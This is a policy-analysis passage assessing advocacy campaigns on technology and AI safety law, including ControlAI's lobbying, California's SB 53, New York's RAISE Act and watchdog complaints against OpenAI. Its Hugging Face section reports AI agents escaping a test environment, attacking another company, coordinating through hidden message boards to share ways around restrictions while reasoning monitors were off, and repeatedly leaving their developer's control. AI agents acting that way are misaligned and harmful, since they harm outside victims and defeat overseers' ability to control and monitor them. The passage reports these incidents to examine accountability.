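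SOPA and PIPA, two bills supported by film studios and record companies, would have let American authorities and copyright owners act against foreign websites accused of piracy. On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia's English edition closed for a day, Google put a black bar over its logo, and millions of people signed petitions or contacted Congress. Leaders in both chambers postponed the bills two days later. The timing strongly suggests that the protest contributed. However, the White House had already criticised parts of the bills, and few campaigns can place their message on some of the world's most visited websites.

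Opponents of SOPA also only had to stop a change, which Baumgartner and colleagues found to be an advantage in Washington. Campaigners for an AI safety law usually have to pass something, often against some of the companies that helped defeat SOPA. Even the SOPA victory was incomplete, because in January 2025 Zoe Lofgren, one of the bill's leading opponents in the House, introduced a narrower bill that would let courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites.

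San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and more than a dozen other cities followed. Most of these police forces hardly used the technology, so a ban changed little for them. Campaigners could point to visible harms, using research on higher error rates for darker-skinned women and reports of wrongful arrests. They reached a much larger audience during the protests after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020.

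Lawmakers' support for restrictions didn't last. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, then allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022, after murders rose. Virginia also loosened its strict limits on local police that year. In 2025 journalists reported that New Orleans police had been receiving live facial-recognition alerts from a private camera network, despite the city's remaining restrictions. A local coalition that could fill a council meeting in 2020 may not have had anyone to check what the police did afterwards. This is one of the clearer cases for permanent watchdog staff, though a watchdog without access to police records might have missed the alerts too.

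### Conditions that recur

A visible harm helped in most of the successful cases. Before campaigners won their largest concessions, mines had maimed people, and mad cow disease and reactor accidents had frightened the public. The exception is the ban on blinding lasers, for which the Red Cross only had to describe an injury that people could easily imagine. Loss of control over an AI system is harder to imagine than blindness, which may be why AI safety groups so often use staged demonstrations.

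Most successful campaigns also found a decision that they or their allies could block, such as an evacuation plan, a supermarket's purchasing or a vote in the Senate. The CCW's consensus rule instead let opponents of an autonomous-weapons treaty block it. Nearly all the successful campaigns had a powerful ally, such as a government, a political party or an industry. Their targets could usually give up the technology without losing much, but Poland and Finland wanted mines again once they thought they needed them.

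These conditions come from a few well-known cases, and it is easy to find a pattern once the outcomes are known. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, reviews security campaigns and gives a somewhat different list: uncertainty about policy, a chance to reframe the issue, strategic partnerships and significant resources. He calls his assessment preliminary. Both lists include alliances. His inclusion of resources supports the claim that capacity matters, but he treats it as one factor among several.

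Capacity seems to have mattered most at the start of a campaign and when an outside event had shaken the opposition. Human Rights Watch made autonomous weapons a diplomatic issue, and the German anti-nuclear movement had spent more than 30 years building a party that could take advantage of the Fukushima accident. Capacity was not enough to overcome a consensus rule or to keep frightened governments in the landmine treaty. An extra campaigner in Geneva could achieve much more by persuading a country like Canada or Norway to host separate negotiations than by recruiting one more small country, which would probably change very little.

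## AI safety campaigns aimed at lawmakers

AI safety groups mostly lobby national and state legislatures, where a majority can pass a bill over other members' objections. This should be easier than winning a treaty by consensus, but a campaign can still win over many lawmakers without changing any law. A governor can veto a state bill, and a British government with a large majority can usually defeat any amendment it dislikes.

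### ControlAI's 125 signatures

ControlAI's campaign in Britain is the best documented of these efforts. The group had no contacts among UK politicians when it began offering them briefings in December 2024 on the risk of extinction from superintelligence. Its staff then ask each politician to sign a public statement. The statement says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

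lgonza and a co-author report that by 5 May 2026, about three staff had held more than 160 meetings and 125 politicians had signed. Of those politicians, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

The totals come from ControlAI itself, but false ones would be fairly easy to challenge, because its *Campaign Statement* names supporters publicly and a politician who had never signed would probably complain. At the end of July, Fortune still reported more than 125 supporters, so recruitment may have slowed after May, or the reporter may have used an old figure.

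Among politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support it, 48.5 percent signed. ControlAI met only politicians who had agreed to a meeting, and those with no interest in AI could ignore its email. This may be partly why the result looks far better than the null results in Camp and colleagues' randomised trials.

The meetings also can't account for every signature. If all 160 meetings had been with different politicians who had not yet signed, a signing rate of 48.5 percent would give about 78 signatures, leaving 47 unexplained. Some politicians signed by email or before their meeting began, and lgonza and the co-author credit emails from ControlAI's supporters with five to ten signatures. A politician who signs before the briefing is more likely to have held the view already.

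Several well-known signatories were working on AI long before ControlAI contacted them. They include Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister; Baroness Kidron, a veteran campaigner on online safety; and Lord Clement-Jones. In Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a record of a Lords debate, Clement-Jones recalls what the chamber's AI committee recommended eight years earlier. ControlAI may still have persuaded these people to speak about extinction.

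lgonza and the co-author accept that some signatories might have reached similar views alone. They still consider ControlAI the main cause, because they found no comparable group of legislators in any other country they checked. This is convincing for the signatures, since nobody can sign a statement that nobody has written. It is less convincing for the beliefs behind them. Legislators elsewhere may have held the same views without anyone asking them to sign anything.

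ControlAI could test the effect of its briefings by offering them to a randomly chosen half of the MPs it has not yet approached, then counting how often MPs in each half raise AI risk in parliamentary speeches and questions. These would be a better measure than signatures, because only the MPs offered briefings would have been invited to sign.

Extra staff seem to produce extra meetings. One ControlAI employee in Canada met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. In the United States, ControlAI used slightly more than one full-time equivalent to brief 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 congressional offices, over a similar period. These results measure only activity, and they come from legislatures where ControlAI previously had no staff. A second employee in Ottawa might get fewer meetings because the first had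 already met the most willing lawmakers.

### Eight other British campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns to judge whether 125 signatures is a lot. Two don't fit the comparison well, because Greenpeace collected pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign from local councillors. The table covers the other six. Its last two columns divide the reported totals by the length of each campaign and by the estimated number of staff who dealt with lawmakers.

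| Campaign | Lawmakers | Duration | Staff dealing with lawmakers | Lawmakers per year | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 3 | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 | 6–12 |
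| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against net zero policies) | 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK (international development) | 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 9 | 1–2 |

ControlAI does well in this comparison partly because its total includes members of the devolved legislatures, while Zero Hour's covers only MPs and peers. ControlAI recruited about 70 MPs and peers a year, or 23 for each member of staff, which is near the bottom of Zero Hour's range. Both campaigns recruited about 35 MPs a year, while the People's Pledge recruited 87.

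The difference in duration also affects the comparison. A campaign usually signs up the most sympathetic politicians first and then slows down, so a sixteen-month average will tend to look better than a forty-year one. The sixteen-month figure is also too short, which raises the average further. Early December 2024 to early May 2026 is seventeen months, and ControlAI dates its briefings from November 2024.

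The lawmakers agreed to different things. The 412 MPs counted for Friends of the Earth's Big Ask had signed an early day motion, which is little more than a list of names in Parliament. Results UK counts members of parliamentary groups it helps run. Signing a statement about human extinction probably carries more risk of ridicule, and lgonza and the co-author reasonably give ControlAI credit for that.

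They also point out that ControlAI started without insiders, celebrities or existing public concern, while every campaign they compared it with had at least one of these. But ControlAI had an advantage they don't list and few new campaigns share, which is that it could quote leaders of the industry it wants to regulate. Its statement opens by citing Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies, who had already called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

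The comparison campaigns are all well known and relatively successful, so they are a demanding standard. But a sample without failures can't show how often a fast start leads to a law. Two of the campaigns recruited about as quickly as ControlAI, and both contributed to major political change. Both also had large public followings, and the authors concede that briefings alone may not be enough. The authors have ties to ControlAI, which had the chance to comment on their draft, so their recommendation to give it more money deserves some caution.

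Support can also disappear quickly. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI has some protection because its signatories come from several parties, but it still loses a supporter in Parliament whenever an MP who signed loses their seat.

The Big Ask got further than ControlAI in about the same time. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the Big Ask began, and the bill became law two years later. After 16 months, ControlAI had two Lords debates and a proposed amendment. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened one of the debates, on an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, on 29 January 2026. A debate can put an issue on the agenda, but it need not commit the government to anything.

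### The shutdown clause

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed adding a new clause, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft the clause, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) has the full text.

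NC12 would have allowed ministers to acquire powers to shut down a data centre, or the AI systems running in it, in an emergency. Ministers would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that essential computer systems were compromised, that an AI system had helped cause this, and that it posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. Ministers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown, and operators could have gone to the High Court. A separate report every six months would have had to cover the development of "superintelligent AI".

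MPs debated it on 16 June, according to Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record. Labour MP Melanie Ward argued that Britain needed to be able to switch off dangerous systems and currently could not. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill already let the government give orders to regulated organisations, such as an order to stop using an AI model and isolate it.

The Commons never voted on NC12. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three proposals that reached a vote that day, and the government defeated them by margins of 84, 107 and 178. The bill then went to the Lords without the clause.

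There is good evidence that advocates wrote legislative text and found MPs to propose it, but NC12 did not change the law. The campaign did get a minister to describe publicly how the government could use its powers against an AI model. That may have some value, because British courts can consult ministers' statements when a law is ambiguous.

The voting margins also suggest that another lobbyist would be most useful lobbying ministers. ControlAI had about 46 MPs on its side, and briefing another five would have made almost no difference to a vote that the government expected to win by 80 or more. Persuading Narayan might have been enough, but ControlAI had hardly any recorded contact with ministers.

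### A government clause in October

The campaign continued in September, when peers called for similar emergency powers, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the bill would criminalise developing superintelligent AI, restrict work on its precursors and require the government to seek a global ban. Individual MPs' bills rarely become law without government support, and this one did not get it. The government said a ban was not the "right approach", although it was considering narrower measures, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

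Britain therefore had a frontier AI bill in Parliament, but no government bill of the kind the 125 signatories had asked for. Ministers instead returned to the cyber bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that on 12 October Narayan promised changes to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks. The UK policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers.

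A week later the government proposed an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed regulations to follow. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the amendment much more broadly. She says it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refused. She objects that Parliament would have about one day to examine it.

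In June, the minister, Narayan, argued that the bill's existing powers were sufficient, but by October wanted more. ControlAI argued for something similar in the months between and may have influenced the change, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

But several other things had changed. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models. Andy Burnham had formed a new government, and the department that wrote the bill no longer existed. Other people were also pressing for changes. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Holmes alone had proposed 48 amendments, that Lord Tarassenko wanted statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, and that Lord Birt wanted a single cyber regulator.

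The break-ins are the most likely reason for the timing. As Smith describes it, the government's clause is mostly about inspection and testing, while NC12 was about shutting systems down, so officials probably didn't copy ControlAI's draft. ControlAI could still plausibly have made a smaller contribution, because by July some MPs and peers already knew the argument about loss of control and had tried to put it into this bill. Segerie thinks advocates should do this kind of preparation before an accident. Internal papers could settle much of this. ControlAI would deserve more credit if they showed that officials had begun work on new powers before July or had used NC12 as a starting point.

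Baroness Kidron won a clearer victory on a different bill. Her amendment would make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism, or one that nobody has assessed for that risk. According to de Wolfe, in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*, peers passed it by 203 votes to 148 against the government's wishes. Kidron had a recent watchdog report to cite, in which eight of ten chatbots were willing to help plan shootings. She was also asking about products already on sale, whereas ControlAI asks politicians to worry about systems that nobody has built. (The Commons can reverse a Lords vote, so this was not yet a law either.)

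By late October, none of the British proposals had changed what companies must do, so it is too early to assess their effects on company conduct or risk. Even a strict British law might do little about the largest risks, because companies develop most of the leading models elsewhere. A power to shut down data centres in London would not stop a model running in Texas. Strict laws may also delay access to useful models. Smith cites GovAI research in which companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. A hospital waiting for a model that could find flaws in its software would be less safe in the meantime.

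The government also promised the AI Security Institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This funding adds to defence-oriented capacity whether or not the clause becomes law, and is far more than a three-person lobbying team costs. A campaign that brought such a decision forward by even a few months would have repaid its cost many times over, but nobody has shown that one did so here.

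### Binding rules in Europe, California and New York

The European Union already has binding rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no specific rules for them. The Future of Life Institute and other groups asked for some, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the omission much harder to defend. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties with voluntary codes, while civil-society groups and many researchers campaigned to keep the duties. The final text kept them, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. Civil-society groups then commented on the code of practice that explains how to comply, though they complained that the companies had better access to its drafters. Advocates contributed to this policy-level success, but the European Parliament also wanted binding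 rules and had a vote on the law.

California offers more direct evidence of who helped write a bill, because outside groups can formally sponsor bills there. Sponsors usually help draft the text and find support for it. Three groups sponsored SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (now Encode AI). The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would also have let the state sue developers over serious harm.

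Anthropic also shaped the bill. After it asked for changes, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for false statements, and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, while some prominent AI scientists and the actors' union supported it. Both chambers passed the bill comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

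When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked a group of experts for advice, and in 2025 they recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. Wiener rewrote a second bill, SB 53, based on their recommendations. Encode AI, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored it, Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

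Supporters gave up a lot to pass SB 53. The law has no shutdown requirement, no new liability for catastrophes and, after Wiener's concession, no outside audits. It requires large developers to report serious incidents and publish safety protocols, but several had already published such protocols. Its main immediate effect on company conduct may therefore be to stop companies from quietly dropping practices they had already adopted.

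Advocates still deserve substantial credit for SB 53. Newsom commissioned the advice that SB 53 followed after vetoing SB 1047, and he would have had less reason to do so without the earlier bill. It is harder to tell whether a larger campaign would have done better. Twice as many lobbyists in the legislature could not have helped SB 1047 much, because it already had the votes to pass. They might have helped in the governor's office, or in defending the audits a year later.

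New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The legislature passed it in June 2025, led by its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, and with support from Encode AI and other safety groups. It passed nine months after SB 1047's veto, which counts against Leicht's fear that a defeat in California would discourage other states. The original text barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after the sponsors agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to SB 53. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

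In Becker's model, if a fine is ten times smaller, the chance of punishment must be ten times greater to deter a company equally well. New York kept a stricter deadline than California for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days, and created an office to oversee developers. But the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so there could not be much evidence of its effect on developers' conduct by the end of 2026.

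### Attempts to override the states

Congress nearly blocked both state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Overriding state law with federal law is called pre-emption. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The margin makes the result look safer than it was. A few days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed to a five-year version of the provision with Senator Ted Cruz, its main supporter. She then abandoned the deal, saying it didn't do enough to protect children and creative artists. Once the provision was clearly going to fail, almost everyone voted against it, including Cruz. Blackburn's decision mattered most, so an advocate who influenced her would have achieved more than one who won over any of the last 40 senators to oppose it.

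AI safety groups such as Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned against the moratorium, as did 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child-safety organisations and musicians. Blackburn's stated reasons were closer to the concerns of the child-safety organisations and musicians than to a fear of losing control of AI. Safety advocates probably helped the coalition, but there is little evidence that the vote depended on them. They were also defending existing policy, which Baumgartner and colleagues found to be easier in Washington than changing it. Defeating the moratorium was a policy success that placed no new duty on any company but left California and New York free to impose some.

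In December 2025 Congress declined to add pre-emption of state AI laws to a defence bill. President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself; that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. Safety groups therefore have to keep lobbyists in Washington even when they have no bill of their own to promote.

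In September 2026 the White House chose a voluntary agreement. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that six companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Safety groups had asked for outside audits for years, but the accord also followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents and public appeals for caution from the companies' own leaders. No public evidence shows that advocates influenced its wording.

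The accord is a legally unenforceable promise about company conduct. Its value will depend on whom the auditors answer to and whether anyone outside the companies can see the audit findings.

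## Watchdog complaints and lawsuits against AI companies

A promise by an AI company restrains it very little if nobody checks whether the company has kept it. Checking from outside usually takes four steps:

1. Find a commitment. The watchdog looks for a promise specific enough to break, in a law, a safety policy or a legal agreement. This takes someone who can read legal drafting closely, and some agreements aren't public.
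2. Compare it with the company's conduct. The main public source is the system card, a company's report on a model's tests and safeguards. Reading one takes technical knowledge, and finding out whether a safeguard was really running takes internal records or an employee who will talk.
3. Publish the finding or report it. The watchdog needs evidence that will survive the company's reply, and contacts among journalists and officials.
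4. Wait for someone with power to act. An attorney general can sue, an investor can withhold money and a customer can leave. The watchdog can only supply evidence and keep asking.

If an authority does act, the watchdog may have had nothing to do with it. Evidence of the watchdog's influence includes whether the authority started after the complaint, whether it cited the watchdog's work, and whether it did what the watchdog had asked for, especially anything nobody else wanted. This evidence is weaker if something else could have prompted the authority to act.

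A lawyer suing a company would rather quote the company's own admissions than a watchdog's report, because the admissions are harder to dispute in court. If a lawsuit doesn't cite the report, that is therefore only weak evidence that the watchdog had no influence.

### Two complaints under SB 53

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and not mislead anyone about doing so. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, so a watchdog that finds a breach must rely on him to act.

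The Midas Project made its first allegation in February, days after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework called for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

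OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

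The September complaint concerned a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI had published in May. It covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI is supposed to assign each new model a level from one to three for each risk, which determines the safeguards. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, which relays a Fortune report, says the Midas Project found no published levels for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

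OpenAI said it complied with the law and had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it still treats as the basis of its approach. But the Midas Project points out that the framework has no separate rating for loss of control. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which safeguards OpenAI's own rules required for Astra.

This allegation is easier to check than the first, because readers can see whether a system card contains the levels. The legal question is harder, because OpenAI may have assigned levels privately, and a court would have to decide whether the framework requires it to publish them.

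The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If a court treated each of the four releases as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $4 million. In Becker's model, a fine of that size would deter a large company only if exposure also made it lose customers or contracts. By mid-November 2026 the state had not announced any SB 53 case over either complaint, so the Midas Project could not claim credit for any enforcement.

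OpenAI's legal promises weakened between the two complaints. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI, compared the older and newer frameworks. The older one commits OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches a critical level of risk, to work with outside testers, and to cover models it uses internally. Under the newer one, OpenAI only "may" seek outside input, and the framework applies mostly to models released to others. The coalition says that violating the newer framework exposes OpenAI to SB 53 penalties.

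OpenAI wrote the newer framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code of practice, so it would probably have written something similar without the February complaint. Even so, the episode suggests a risk in expanding watchdog work under a law like SB 53, which lets companies write their own rules. If outsiders catch companies breaking precise rules, the companies have a reason to write vaguer ones. Lawmakers would then need to set minimum standards alongside any expansion of watchdog work. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, complained about how little SB 53 requires.

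Another person reading system cards would probably have found the same omissions. An extra lawyer at the Midas Project might have used them to build a stronger case, but that would help only if the attorney general had the staff to bring it and was willing to.

### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all humanity. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control over its business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could object because they supervise charities.

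Two coalitions campaigned against the plan. Not For Private Gain, which includes staff of LASST and Encode AI, focused on keeping the business bound to the mission. EyesOnOpenAI, a group of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, wanted to keep the nonprofit's many billions of dollars in assets under independent charitable control.

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the original plan and said the nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. That October, both attorneys general let the revised plan proceed in return for 20 concessions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the most important for safety:

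- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, directors may consider only the mission and not the interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair doesn't sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

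The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) claims that EyesOnOpenAI was "one of the driving forces" behind California's investigation and OpenAI's change of plan. The timing is consistent with some influence in California. Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* urged Attorney General Rob Bonta to investigate OpenAI's nonprofit status, which the group had already asked him to do earlier that year. A petition on the San Francisco Foundation's website set out the legal basis for him to protect the nonprofit's assets.

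Delaware does not credit the coalitions in its account. According to the state, Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 in reaction to news of the plan, and "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta led OpenAI to change it. Officials, like campaigners, have an obvious reason to claim credit for a success.

Before the October 2025 agreements, the coalitions had asked for an investigation and for protection of the charity. Nonprofit control fits those demands, but Jennings says it was also one of her aims from the start. Nothing from her office or in the coalitions' 2026 accounts shows that a coalition was the first to propose the narrower terms, such as the chair's right to attend meetings. The negotiating drafts would show who proposed them first, if they were published.

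The officials had other reasons to be strict. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, had sued over its move away from the nonprofit model, and ArcaMax reports that he wanted more than $130 billion. The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI in September 2025 about deaths linked to its chatbot. The officials would almost certainly have done some kind of review without the coalitions. The coalitions may well have made it more demanding, especially in California, but the public record doesn't show by how much.

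### Whether OpenAI kept the concessions

At least one of the powers that the agreements protected has affected OpenAI's conduct. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for information had delayed others. But the committee existed before the agreements, and Not For Private Gain couldn't establish when or why the committee used its power. The benefit of the agreements depends on whether the committee would have lost that power under the original plan.

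In September 2026 five people from LASST and Encode AI published a review of compliance with all 20 concessions. Their verdicts were:

| Verdict | Concessions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The nonprofit can appoint and remove directors |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Leaders meet the attorneys general regularly |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission on safety |
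| Uncertain | 1 | Independent directors run three board committees |
| Not yet due | 2 | OpenAI publishes an annual report |

The reviewers could confirm full compliance with only a quarter of the concessions. "Presumed" mostly means that they had seen no sign of a breach. They could not read the contract that gives the committee its approval right, and they found no evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Most of their verdicts are cautious, although their organisations have opposed OpenAI in court and in public.

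The attorneys general could demand the contract, but more reviewers would not have made it public. The reviewers asked the attorneys general to look closely at what OpenAI disclosed in its first annual report. EyesOnOpenAI had gone further in May, asking Bonta to revisit the deal and commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, AI agents running on those models escaped the test environment and reached the internet. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole internal credentials and copied private code.

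OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In May, employees noticed agents using an improvised message board. In late June, its responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI realised that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had detected it, reported it to law enforcement and announced it publicly. The monitors that OpenAI uses to read models' reasoning had not been running on the test.

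The victim, not an AI watchdog, discovered the attack, and outside investigators then added detail. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research published an independent investigation on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. Not For Private Gain cites these reports as finding that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators would have needed OpenAI's internal records to learn this, so they depended on its cooperation.

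Other researchers found incidents that companies had not announced. Capital describes a case disclosed in early September, in which thousands of OpenAI's agents used an old German wiki forum to swap answers and ways around their restrictions, posting about 18,000 messages in six weeks. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* says that AI companies disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers discovered them.

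These discoveries are better evidence for adding people than the SB 53 complaints are. Escaped agents leave traces on other people's websites, which researchers can search without the company's permission. There are many websites to search, so a second team might find incidents the first missed.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, under which it would lean towards disclosure even when unsure whether an incident mattered. The researchers' discoveries concerned the same problem and came shortly before the framework, so they probably contributed to it. But by then journalists and several states were also putting pressure on OpenAI.

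### What the authorities relied on

Three legal documents that followed the attack drew mainly on companies' own words, official inquiries and the press:

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Main evidence | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Attorneys general of 15 states, by letter | News reports; Hugging Face's and OpenAI's accounts | Keep records; protect whistleblowers; stop the tests until they are safe |
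| 12 November | Public Citizen and three other nonprofits, by lawsuit | Company leaders' warnings; company statements; known incidents | Ban systems more capable than current ones |
| 16 November | California, by lawsuit | OpenAI's admissions and reports; incidents that OpenAI and others identified | Safe testing; penalties; surrender of profits |

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues sent the letter less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. It cites Reuters, the BBC and Tom's Hardware, but no watchdog group. All 15 signatories were Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, so an incident with an identifiable victim drew in officials from both parties. Advocates had found this hard to achieve for more distant risks.

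California Attorney General Bonta opened his investigation in September. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which in California means harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The laws listed on its first page don't include SB 53. According to the opening pages, which name no watchdog group, OpenAI itself told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

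One of the complaint's arguments does resemble the watchdogs' work. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies and that the attack was foreseeable, both points Not For Private Gain had made in its September review. But the 15-state letter had already listed several missed warnings in August, so Bonta didn't need the review to reach that conclusion.

The restructuring campaign could have helped less directly. The 2025 agreement required regular meetings between OpenAI's leaders and Bonta's office, so his staff already knew the company and may have acted more quickly as a result. Bonta said the office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). However, an attack reported around the world would have got the office's attention anyway.

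The state also had trouble getting information. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively and published detailed reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He added that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic's and Meta's models had also broken into other organisations' systems, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious.

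California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI misled. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either sum.

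Lawsuits that rely on a company's own reports could discourage reporting. A company that expects each admission to appear in a complaint has a reason to investigate less or describe incidents vaguely. Mandatory incident reporting reduces this problem, but only if someone can tell when a company has left out an incident. Researchers who independently search for traces of incidents can also help with this.

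### The suit to stop development

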